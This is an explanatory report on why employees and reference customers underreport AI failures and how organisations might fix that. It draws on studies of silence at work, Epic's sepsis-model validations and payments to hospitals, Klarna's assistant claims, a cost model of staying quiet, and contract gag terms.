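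*Reporting bad news about software projects* (Tan, Smith and colleagues, 2003) names two other influences on reporting: the organisation's climate and information asymmetry, where employees know things their managers don't. Asymmetry is high at the insurer if only the handler sees the original draft. Regular audits would reduce it.

Managers who hear a warning may carry on anyway. Keil (1998), in *Blowing the Whistle*, interviewed 42 information systems auditors and asked roughly 30 of them about reporting troubled projects. One said that telling an executive to end a project would be "career suicide". Others had spoken up and seen management ignore them, which Keil calls the "deaf effect". An auditor who kept sending reports up the hierarchy was taken to lunch, thanked and told the company no longer needed him. Another thought executives had dismissed a warning because the head of information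 systems and the project manager were telling them something different. The interviews show how warnings fail, but not how often, because Keil recruited only auditors who had agreed to a follow-up interview.

### Why AI pilots may be harder

Few studies have measured whether staff report AI errors to their own employers. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees in the UK. Of the employees, 28% had seen AI produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work, and three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour because they feared retaliation. Yet 90% of executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns. Writer, which sells AI systems to companies, ran the survey, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the gap between staff and executives is what Morrison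 and Milliken's model predicts.

**The sponsor's career.** A pilot usually has a senior sponsor who argued for it. BINUS's *Misreporting triggers mismanagement* (2014), a summary of research on project reporting, warns that putting a senior executive in charge can increase misreporting, because the executive's career ambitions skew results towards the positive. At the insurer, the sponsor is the head of claims, who has praised the assistant on the developer's website. The research covers other kinds of project, but it seems safe to infer that AI sponsors behave in the same way.

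Staff may fear that reporting an AI failure will make them look incompetent or resistant. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites studies in which people who admitted to using AI were trusted less and judged less competent. In an experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when an evaluator could see them using it, even though this lowered their performance. The evaluators penalised three additional uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. In a Harris Poll of 1,158 American workers, reported in INTOO's *The Hidden Culture Issue Slowing AI Adoption*, a quarter would not feel comfortable telling others at work that they had used AI for a task.

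These studies are about admitting to AI use, which is no secret at an insurer where every handler has the assistant. Staff there may worry more about seeming hostile to AI, though there is less evidence for this fear. One lecturer quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would not tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because they "are in love with AI". Morrison and Milliken describe the same problem when managers mistake criticism for resistance to change.

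**Errors that look like the user's fault.** *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* (Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,933 Swiss physicians about electronic medical records. The software wasn't necessarily AI, but doctors faced much the same decision about whether to report its failures. Of the 398 who had experienced a safety incident linked to the software in the previous four weeks, half had not used a formal reporting channel and 17.6% had told nobody. Physicians formally reported 70.5% of incidents involving crashes or slow performance, but only 36.9% of those in which someone selected the wrong patient.

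A crash is obviously the software's fault, while opening the wrong file looks like the doctor's mistake, even if a confusing screen caused it. Schwappach and colleagues did not test this explanation, and fewer than one in ten invited physicians completed their survey. But *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that errors blamed on a doctor's skill are especially hard to collect through voluntary reports. A handler who posts a letter with a false exclusion has also missed an error, so handlers may find the most harmful letters the hardest to report.

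Presenting the AI as a colleague may create a different problem. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, describes a Boston Consulting Group experiment in which more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals checked the same document, which contained several errors. Those who believed a named AI "employee" had written it found fewer errors and were more inclined to blame the AI than themselves. The insurer would be wise not to give its assistant a human name and a place on the organisation chart.

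Nobody appears to have tested a complete reporting procedure in an AI pilot. The five measures that follow draw on the research above and on experience in hospitals, and some have better support than others.

### Name a recipient outside the pilot team

The insurer could ask a manager in its risk department to receive all reports about the assistant, with a deputy to cover absences. Neither should work for the head of claims. One of Keil's auditors said that reporting to the person who runs the project is "a problem with the structure", and Milliken and colleagues recommend a channel outside the usual hierarchy. The reversed result in Petter and colleagues' experiment also supports this, but only weakly, because the original study found the opposite.

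Handlers may still feel they are going behind their boss's back, so the head of claims should tell them in person that they are expected to report directly to the risk manager.

The recipient also needs time. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* found that hospital incident reports often went to unit managers who had many other duties. At ten minutes each, the insurer's 60 monthly reports take ten hours. If better reporting raises the number to 150, they will take 25 hours, and the insurer has to plan for that increase. It also has to give the recipient direct access to senior executives. Boom Management's *Projectrapportage vijf fatale instinkers*, a Dutch summary of research on project reporting, notes that executives often take bad news less seriously from people without a formal oversight role.

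An outside recipient can make people defensive. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes some projects in which teams found the auditors' scrutiny unfair and began to report defensively. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and became stricter, which made the teams more defensive still. One auditor in Keil's earlier interviews avoided this by offering to deliver bad news for a project manager whose boss had set an unrealistic deadline: "we'll be the ugly people here". The insurer's risk manager could make team leaders the same offer.

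### Keep the form short

The form could open from a button beside each draft. The handler highlights the false sentence and chooses "caught before posting", "already posted" or "not sure". The software adds the draft number, model version, instructions and policy text, which the developer needs to reproduce the failure. Schwappach and colleagues recommend a similar button in medical records software, with a screenshot and technical data attached. The form shouldn't ask for a cause or a solution, because many employees already believe they need one before they may speak up.

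A button alone won't produce complete figures, so the insurer will still need its audits to estimate the total. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Several said it was difficult to get colleagues to record AI errors consistently, even with a button on the screen, which some clicked and others didn't.

Staff also need to know what counts as a failure. A radiologist in the same study complained that nobody had defined an "AI adverse event". *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* summarises interviews with twelve clinicians at an Australian hospital, some of whom did not regard near misses as errors. The insurer could set a simple rule that staff report every draft in which they had to correct a statement about what the policy covers.

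### Agree in advance when to stop

It is easier to agree on what would stop a pilot before it begins, when its sponsor has no results to defend. Later, the same people may resist stopping it. Keil recounts how the London Stock Exchange's chief executive struggled to persuade other decision-makers to abandon Taurus, a project to automate the settlement of trades. The chief executive recalled that they were "fighting to find some reason to carry on". Such cases show that failing projects are hard to stop, but they don't prove that criteria agreed beforehand would have helped, so this measure rests more on inference than the others.

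The insurer's assistant is already in use, but the company can still set a limit before it knows the result of its next audit. It could decide, for example, that if more than 2% of the audited drafts that mention an exclusion contain a false one, handlers will write all such letters themselves until the problem is fixed. The earlier audit found 40 bad drafts among 1,250, or 3.2%, which would have triggered the pause.

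If each of the 5,000 letters takes ten minutes longer to write by hand during a pause, the 100 handlers will need about 830 extra hours a month, or more than eight hours each. The head of claims would then have a strong motive to argue that the limit was too strict. The risk department should therefore order the pause, and nobody should change the limit between an audit and the decision based on it.

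The limit should depend on audits, not on the number of staff reports. Otherwise, a team leader who likes the assistant could keep it running by discouraging reports. A percentage limit can also miss a rare but very harmful failure, such as a letter that wrongly denies temporary housing to a family after a fire, so the risk manager should have the power to order a pause based on a single report.

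### Answer every report

Staff who get no answer have little reason to report again. One physician told Schwappach and colleagues about a problem that had been reported to both the hospital's incident reporting system and the software's support service, with no response or improvement. A radiologist interviewed by Chow and colleagues had learned that co-workers give more feedback if they hear what happened to it, "otherwise it just fades off". *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes a hospital programme that increased doctors' reports of suspected diagnostic errors. The programme combined reminders, time set aside for reflection and monthly progress reports, so the increase can't be credited to the progress reports alone.

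The insurer's risk manager could reply to the handler's report within five working days with a message such as, "You were right, the policy doesn't exclude slow leaks. We have sent your draft to the developer and are checking 300 similar letters." If the handler was wrong, the reply should explain why and thank them anyway. A monthly note to all handlers could list the most common errors and what has changed as a result.

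Staff will stop sending reports if the same false exclusion appears month after month, even if they get polite replies. If the developer hasn't responded, the risk manager should tell staff, or they will assume their own company ignored their reports.

### Keep reports out of performance reviews

The insurer should promise in writing that reports about the assistant won't count for or against anyone in reviews, bonuses or promotions. The promise has to cover letters the handler has already posted, because those are the most embarrassing to report and the most urgent to correct. It doesn't need to protect someone who deliberately sends a false letter. The interviews support such a promise, since many employees feared punishment or a bad reputation. So does Edmondson's hospital study, in which nurses who expected blame hid their errors.

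The insurer must also limit who can see the reports. A draft number identifies the handler even if the form has no field for a name, so team leaders should receive only summaries. Full anonymity would protect handlers better, but the risk manager couldn't easily reply to them or ask questions.

The promise can't prevent informal retaliation. A team leader may guess who reported a problem and give that person worse shifts, and colleagues may call them a complainer. Once a year, the risk manager could compare the ratings and shifts of frequent reporters with those of other handlers. With only 100 people, though, the comparison would reveal only large differences. Legal protection for whistleblowers may help in serious cases, but few handlers will want to go to court over worse shifts.

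Productivity targets can also discourage reports without anyone intending it. In *Can we talk?* (2021), Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues surveyed employees of a large healthcare organisation over three weeks. Those who felt empowered withheld less bad news from their supervisors, especially where there was less emphasis on the bottom line. If the insurer judges handlers by the number of letters they finish per hour, the time they spend on each report lowers their score. The insurer should count that time as part of the job.

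## Weighing what a reference customer gains by staying quiet

Suppose the insurer's handlers do report false exclusions, and the risk manager now has a file of 60 confirmed cases. The insurer still has to decide whether to send that file to the developer. A frank report could cost it the discount it gets as a reference customer.

### What each side gets

A reference customer lends the developer its name and often its executives' time for sales calls and conference talks. In return, it may get a discount as well as faster support, early access to new features, a say in what the developer builds next, or publicity as an innovator. The contract may mention only the discount. If the developer's engineers answer the customer's calls first as a favour, they can stop without breaking any promise, and the customer knows it.

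A good reference helps the developer by reassuring buyers who can't tell from a demonstration how the product will perform in their own work. In *Defining, measuring, and managing business reference value*, Kumar, Petersen and Leone (2013) present a three-step method for quantifying this benefit. They define a client's business reference value as the ability of its reference to influence prospects to buy, and the degree to which it does so. The method relies on what people report afterwards about how much the references mattered.

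Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that a new customer will bring the developer $500,000 in profit. The customer says that references account for 20% of its decision, and that the insurer's reference accounts for half of that. The insurer's reference is then worth $50,000 on this sale, or $600,000 a year if it helps equally with 12 sales a year. The developer could give the insurer $400,000 a year in discounts and support and still profit from the arrangement.

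Kumar and his co-authors used data from a financial services firm and a telecommunications firm to test what drives reference value. They found four groups of drivers: the length of the relationship, the client's size, the medium of the reference, and how well the reference matches the prospect. The clients with the highest reference value were not the ones whose own purchases were worth most over time. A customer that spends little may therefore have more bargaining power than it thinks, although the developer also has more to lose if that customer talks about failures.

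References can also raise the price the early customer will pay. *The Strategic Impact of References in Business Markets* (Godes, 2012) uses a mathematical model of one manufacturer with a new technology and two possible customers. The manufacturer commits in advance to helping information about the product's performance flow from the early customer to the later one. If nobody yet knows how good the technology is, this commitment lets the manufacturer sell to one customer first and give it exclusive use for a while. That head start is valuable, so the manufacturer can charge more for it.

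The model also covers the case where a manufacturer knows the quality of its product but its customers don't. A reference programme can then signal good quality, since a manufacturer with a poor product has more to fear from what customers will say. But the signal convinces early customers only if it comes with large discounts. In the basic version of the model, the manufacturer ends up encouraging references whatever its product's quality, so a programme doesn't signal quality. It can do so again if the manufacturer's own information is partly random.

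A buyer shouldn't treat the existence of a reference programme as evidence that the product is good. Its value as a signal seems to depend on customers being candid. If they keep quiet about failures, even a developer with a very bad product has little to fear from running one.

### References that the supplier picks

The developer usually decides which customers a prospect may talk to, which can bias what the prospect hears even if every reference is honest. Hada, Grewal and Lilien studied this arrangement in *Supplier-Selected Referrals* (2014).

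Suppose a developer has 20 customers, and six of them have had serious problems. A prospect who called three customers at random would have a 68% chance of reaching at least one of the six. If the developer chooses the three, the chance is close to zero. The prospect would hear the same three recommendations even if 17 of the 20 customers had had serious problems. The prospect therefore learns only that the developer has at least three satisfied customers.

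The selection also gives satisfied customers a reason to stay on the list. A reference that starts mentioning false exclusions in sales calls will probably get fewer calls, and may then find it harder to justify its discount. A prospect can reduce the bias by asking for the full list of customers and choosing whom to call. It can also ask each reference what went wrong in the past six months, which is hard to answer with general praise.

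### Epic's payments to hospitals

Epic Systems sells medical records software to a large share of American hospitals. It also offers them a model that predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so a reliable warning would be very valuable. Hundreds of hospitals used the first version, which calculated a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes.

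In July 2021 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* describes the "honor roll" programme behind the payments, which Epic launched in 2017. Hospitals that began using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Glenn Cohen, who directs a health law centre at Harvard, objected that Epic boasted of its adoption rates while in effect paying for adoption. He added that Epic had not published how it calculated the awards.

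Epic answered that the programme was voluntary and that it did not charge for the sepsis model. Hospitals in the programme had to use some tool for predicting sepsis early, but they could buy one from another company or build their own.

Employees of several major health systems told STAT that Epic's sepsis model routinely failed to identify sepsis in advance and often raised false alarms. STAT also reported that hospital researchers might worry about complicating their employer's relationship with Epic if they published negative results. They also couldn't disclose Epic's proprietary information, and that restriction can keep a hospital quiet without any payment.

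### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Transparency* (2025), a University of Texas case study, credits the first full independent test of the sepsis model to a team with access to one hospital's records. The University of Michigan team's paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), covered 27,697 patients and their 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

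The model's area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. A perfect model gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5.

The researchers also looked at what happens if the model alerts staff whenever a score reaches 6, which is within Epic's recommended range. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but the patient had sepsis in only 843 of them (12%). It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), but it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

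Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two results in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and hospitals bill for it inconsistently. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores generated after a clinician intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

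Epic disputed the study. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. Epic said a higher alert level would suit ward staff better because it would cause fewer false alarms. It also argued that if used in real time, the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

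With a higher alert level, the model would have missed even more than 67% of the cases, and the area under the curve doesn't depend on the alert level, so the complaint about that level is a poor defense of the model. The 183 patients are a better one, because a model that ranks patients poorly can still find some who need help. But finding them would have taken about 38 alerts for each patient.

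Epic also told Becker's that two customers had reduced sepsis deaths with the model, Prisma Health by 22% and Yale by 7%. Both results may be real, since a hospital can save lives by organising a fast response around a mediocre alert. But Epic chose which customers to name, and two successes are weak evidence about the hundreds of other hospitals.

One hospital's good experience may not carry over to another. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Epic's model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A community hospital could honestly recommend it to a cancer centre and still mislead the buyer. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's performance scores in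 earlier outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

### The overhaul and the latest results

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company began recommending training the model on each hospital's own data before use. It also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

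A second Michigan study of the old version made the problem with antibiotic orders clearer. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* puts the model's accuracy at 87% using predictions from the entire hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62% when the researchers used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only predictions made before a blood culture was ordered. They suspected that the model was partly picking up clinicians' own suspicions. Epic replied that other organisations' studies of the same model in clinical use had found lower odds of death and faster antibiotics.

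The new version ranks patients by sepsis risk much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions at four American health systems, and the new one did better at every site. It still produces many false alarms. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours.

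These alerts were live, so they may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They also found that the model ranked patients by risk well but raised many false alarms. Under one definition of sepsis, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered a lactate test, which they use when they suspect sepsis.

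*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of several Epic models. Three models, including the old sepsis model, performed worse than Epic had reported. But Epic's model for predicting patient deterioration nearly matched its reported figure, scoring 0.79 against 0.80.

| Test of the sepsis model | Version | Size | Area under the curve |
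|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures, three sites | Old | Not comparable | 0.76–0.83 |
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | Old | 38,455 stays | 0.63 |
| Patel and colleagues, three studies pooled | Old | 922,754 patients | 0.65 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Old | 227,091 encounters | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | New | 227,091 encounters | 0.82–0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | New | 198,494 encounters | 0.85–0.94 |

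The rows differ in their definitions of sepsis and their mixes of patients, so only the two rows from the same four health systems allow a direct comparison of the versions. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

### What the payments prove

The payments do not prove that any hospital hid results. Testing a model takes analysts, good data and months of work, so many hospitals probably never had a result to hide. Those that did may have told Epic in private. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that Epic began work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. Epic may have been responding to complaints from hospitals, or it may have found the weaknesses itself. If hospitals complained, Epic heard about the problem well before other users could read about it.

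Some hospitals have taken Epic's money and published criticism. Becker's Hospital Review's *64 health systems make Epic's 2025 Honor Roll* (2025) lists MetroHealth, Emory and Oregon Health & Science University, three of the four health systems in the 2026 comparison. MetroHealth was in the top tier again in August 2026, six months after the paper drew attention to the false alarms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026). Emory and Oregon were no longer on the honor roll, but neither were systems such as Jefferson Health that weren't in the study. The lists contain no evidence that Epic punishes critics.

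The grants are still large enough to matter to a hospital. FMOL Health in Louisiana received $755,000 in 2026. NYC Health + Hospitals (2025) announced a $748,000 grant in a press release in which two of its executives praised the programme or Epic's system. The release lists nine categories on which Epic judges hospitals, including ease of use, patient experience and "staying current", but none is named for finding or reporting faults.

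### Klarna's claims for its OpenAI assistant

Publicity can be worth more to a partner than a grant. On 27 February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced the first month's results of a customer service assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* reproduces the announcement. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million that year.

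Both companies benefited from the announcement. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said Klarna was "at the very forefront among our partners", according to Silicon Canals. Fortune (2024) called Klarna OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig" and noted that it was approaching profitability and reportedly considering a stock market listing. A company in that position has investors to impress, so admitting that the assistant was struggling could hurt it even if OpenAI didn't mind.

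Klarna later changed course. Chum (2026) reports in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* that the company discovered it needed experts for complicated cases. The Polish title means "Klarna laid off 700 employees", but the 700 in the 2024 announcement described the assistant's workload. The two numbers are easy to confuse because Klarna also cut about 700 people, nearly 10% of its 7,000 staff, in May 2022. The assistant can't have caused those layoffs, because Klarna didn't team up with OpenAI until 2023.

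The need for experts doesn't contradict the 2024 figures, because averages can hide trouble with difficult cases. Suppose that 90% of a company's chats are simple and 10% are complicated, and that customers rate both 4.0 out of 5 when people handle them. After an assistant takes over, ratings for simple chats rise to 4.1 because the answers come faster, while ratings for complicated ones fall to 3.1. The average is still 4.0, so the company can truthfully announce that satisfaction hasn't changed. A disputed refund may also take longer than a month to go wrong.

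There is no public evidence that Klarna hid failures from OpenAI, and it may have reported every difficult case. But a buyer who read the announcement in 2024 learned how much work the assistant did but not which customers it served badly. Klarna remains enthusiastic about AI. In a press release of 17 November 2026, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that finds and buys products for customers through WhatsApp and iMessage.

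### When silence pays

In a simple model, a partner with something to lose decides whether to report a failure by comparing the expected loss from staying quiet with the expected loss from reporting. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The insurer's estimates are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Insurer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the failure becomes public if the insurer doesn't report it | 15% |
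| *q* | Chance that it becomes public if the insurer does report it | 5% |
| *L* | The insurer's loss if the failure becomes public | $1,000,000 |
| *B* | Value of the discount and other reference benefits | $400,000 |
| λ | Chance that reporting costs the insurer those benefits | 30% |
| *c* | Cost of preparing the report, including legal advice | $15,000 |

A report makes exposure less likely because the developer can fix the fault before a journalist or a court finds it. The two expected costs are:

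Staying quiet: *pL* = 0.15 × $1,000,000 = $150,000

Reporting: *qL* + λ*B* + *c* = $50,000 + $120,000 + $15,000 = $185,000

Reporting is the cheaper choice only if

(*p* − *q*)*L* > λ*B* + *c*

For the insurer, the left side is $100,000 and the right side is $135,000, so it stays quiet even if nobody threatens it or asks it to hide anything.

Making reports easier to write would not change the result. Even if *c* fell to zero, the insurer would still weigh a $100,000 gain from reporting against an expected loss of $120,000. The chance of losing the benefits, λ, matters much more. The insurer would report if it put λ below about 21% instead of at 30%. Partners usually have to guess this number, because few have seen what happens to a reference customer that complains. A developer that would never withdraw a discount can still lose reports if its customers think it might. Contract terms that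 protect the discount could correct that belief.

A $1 million grant deters a hospital from publishing only to the extent that publishing puts the grant at risk. If the hospital sees a 2% risk of losing it, the expected loss is $20,000, less than the invented insurer expects to lose from its much smaller benefits. For a company in Klarna's position, λ depends heavily on who receives the report. The company might lose nothing by reporting privately to the developer, but a public admission would almost certainly end the good publicity.

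Fixing the problem quietly makes reporting it to the developer even less attractive. Suppose the insurer adds a second check to its letters, and the chance of exposure without a report falls from 15% to 7%. A report would now reduce the insurer's expected loss by only $20,000 and would still cost $135,000.

The model's weakest assumption is that exposure costs the same whether or not the insurer has reported the failure. Customers, courts and supervisors may well be harsher on a company that knew and said nothing. If exposure after silence costs $1.5 million instead of $1 million, the expected cost of staying quiet without the second check rises to $225,000. Reporting still costs $185,000, so the insurer would report.

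The decision may also fall to an executive whose interests differ from the company's. The head of claims would bear much of the embarrassment of a report, while the insurer would bear most of the loss if the failure were exposed, which might happen after the head of claims has moved to another job. That executive could keep quiet even when the company would gain by reporting.

### What the insurer's sum leaves out

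In the earlier example, policyholders give up $1.2 million a year in valid claims. The calculation reflects their losses only through *L*, which covers what the insurer would lose in compensation, legal fees and business if the failure became public. If it never does, the insurer keeps the money it should have paid them. An honest company wouldn't count that money as a benefit, but keeping it makes silence even more profitable.

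The calculation also omits the developer's other customers. Suppose ten other insurers use the same assistant, with the same undetected fault, and face the same 15% chance of losing $1 million. If a report leads to a fix that reduces this chance to 5%, each of them saves an expected $100,000, or $1 million in all. The first insurer would be only $35,000 worse off for reporting. The ten could easily cover that amount between them, but they don't know there is anything to pay for. The developer has contracts with all eleven and could promise the money before anyone knows which customer will find the next fault.

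## Removing contract terms that stop partners from speaking

So far the insurer has considered only whether to tell the developer about its 60 confirmed cases, and few contracts forbid that. It may also want to warn the ten other insurers that use the same assistant, but its lawyers will first have to check the contract for gag terms, which prohibit or discourage a partner from telling others how a product performs.

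### Where to find gag terms

Contracts don't label gag terms as such. They tend to sit inside clauses that also have a legitimate purpose, so the exact wording matters.

The confidentiality clause is the best place to start. It normally protects information such as source code and prices, but if its definition of confidential information includes "the performance of the service", it covers every failure the customer sees. Many definitions are vaguer. OpenAI's *Business terms* cover information the recipient would reasonably understand to be confidential in the circumstances. Whether that includes an error rate of 0.5% is debatable. The insurer measured the rate itself, so it can argue that the rate was never the developer's information. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* exclude anything the recipient develops independently, without using the other side's confidential information. An audit of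 the insurer's own letters probably qualifies, unless the auditors relied on technical documents the developer supplied in confidence.

Publicity clauses usually stop each side from using the other's name or logo without consent. They become gag terms when they also require a partner to get the developer's approval before sharing examples of what the product does. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*, a study of electronic health records, quotes a senior official at an American medical centre whose software vendor asked to approve every screenshot before publication. The official was not allowed to share the document containing this rule. According to the study, vendors defended such restrictions by arguing that screenshots were their intellectual property.

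A non-disparagement clause forbids negative remarks, even true ones. A clause can do this without using the word "disparage". Luma AI, which makes a video generator, forbids customers to use its service or output "in a manner otherwise detrimental to Luma's business", according to a copy of its terms on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in online terms. The clause is probably aimed at competitors, but it might also apply to a customer who posts a garbled clip to warn other buyers.

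Some contract terms ban publishing test results. Software lawyers call these DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle then barred customers from publishing such tests. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026) records that Luma's terms, as updated in May 2026, ban publishing "benchmarks or performance information about the Services". The tracker lists this type of clause on 281 of 352 platforms, but its other examples include Tinder's rule against displaying phone numbers. The category therefore seems to cover restrictions on use in general, so we can't tell from the count how common benchmark bans are.

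The last type of term lets a developer withdraw early access whenever it likes. It doesn't mention speech, but it gives testers who want to keep their access a reason not to criticize the developer. OpenAI's 2024 terms for safety researchers, for example, let the company withdraw any feature without notice. Researchers have some reason to worry about losing access. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes a wider trend in which technology companies have reduced researchers' access to data and tools, started charging for it, or ended it.

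### What a study of 86 AI products found

Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined the standard terms of 86 products, collected between January and May 2025. They studied copyright and legal disputes, so they did not count confidentiality clauses, benchmark bans or non-disparagement clauses. Their study is therefore not evidence of how common these gag terms are. But several of the terms they did count affect customers who want to speak about AI failures.

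| Term | Products, out of 86 | Why it matters to a customer who wants to speak |
|---|---|---|
| One side can change the terms without the other's agreement | 83 | A gag term can appear after the customer has signed up |
| The written terms cancel earlier promises | 58 | An account manager's assurance that "you can tell anyone" may be worthless |
| Disputes go to arbitration | 47 | A private arbitrator, not a public court, may decide a dispute about a failure |
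| Disputes must stay confidential | 13 | The customer may be unable to discuss a dispute about a failure |

Of the 83 products whose terms could change this way, 76 had terms that expressly gave that power to the provider and not the user. In 47, the provider did not have to give meaningful notice. Some providers promised only to update the "last revised" date at the top of the page.

The sample is mostly popular web products. Newman and Sawicki left out four business products because their providers rely heavily on private contracts. The insurer probably has such a contract, and its terms may be better or worse than the public ones. The insurer should still check whether the contract incorporates the developer's online policies. If it does, the developer may be able to add a benchmark ban to one of those policies without renegotiating the contract.

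### Terms that forbid speech and terms that make it risky

A benchmark ban makes publishing results a breach of contract. If the developer instead has a right to withdraw access, the customer may publish, but the developer can respond by ending the arrangement. Under a vague confidentiality clause, the customer can't be sure whether speaking would be a breach. A legislature can declare a ban void fairly easily, but it will struggle to force a developer to renew a discount or invite the same tester back, and a developer can always give another reason for refusing.

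A court may enforce a gag term. American courts generally treat online terms as binding if the user clicked to accept them. But in 2003 a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from using a clause that forbade customers to publish reviews or test results without its consent. The court objected to the clause's misleading wording and did not hold that every such ban was invalid. Courts are also less willing to enforce a promise to hide lawbreaking from the authorities. It is very uncertain how courts would treat other gag terms, especially those that two companies negotiated through lawyers.

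A contract term can keep people quiet even if no court would enforce it. Newman and Sawicki cite research showing that unenforceable non-compete clauses still deterred employees from changing jobs. They therefore recommend penalties for companies that overuse one-sided terms, since a company loses nothing by including a term if the only consequence is that the term is void. The same reasoning applies to gag terms, because few customers will pay a lawyer to find out whether they may post a screenshot.

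### Tesla's early-access drivers

In October 2020 Tesla released "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance feature that can steer a car through city streets, to a limited number of employees and customers. They tested the unfinished software on public roads. A year later, NHTSA (2021), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to Tesla about reports that these drivers had signed non-disclosure agreements. The agreements allegedly limited their freedom to share anything that made the feature look bad or to discuss it with certain people.

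In the letter, dated 12 October 2021, NHTSA explained that it relies on consumers' reports to find safety defects, so any agreement that might "prevent or dissuade" the drivers from reporting safety concerns to it was "unacceptable". It also objected to limits on what drivers could say in public, because these too made it harder to obtain safety information. An investigator can find a driver's video of a car swerving even if the driver never intended to contact a regulator. Drivers' accounts are also a useful check when a manufacturer's crash reports arrive late, as some of Tesla's later did.

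The letter came with an order for Tesla to hand over the agreements and state whether ordinary owners had to accept similar terms to use Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. An officer of the company had to sign the answers under oath by 1 November. Tesla faced fines of up to $22,992 a day, capped at about $115 million, if it didn't answer fully. The order defined a non-disclosure agreement as any agreement that "limits or discourages in any way" the sharing of information about the feature, so Tesla also had to hand over agreements that discouraged sharing without banning it.

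Tesla reportedly dropped the agreement. The letter alone doesn't show that regulatory pressure was the reason, and it contains no finding that the agreement was illegal. NHTSA already had an open investigation into Tesla's vehicles and a general power to demand information, which it used to ask about the contracts, so it did not need a special law against gag terms. An authority with neither would have been in a much weaker position.

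### The Sora testers

In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, objected to their terms without any regulator's involvement. They published an open letter and put a tool online that let the public generate videos through their access. They complained that they were doing unpaid testing for a very valuable company, and that OpenAI had to approve every output before they could share it. They thought the programme served publicity more than art or criticism, but said they did not oppose AI as an artistic tool.

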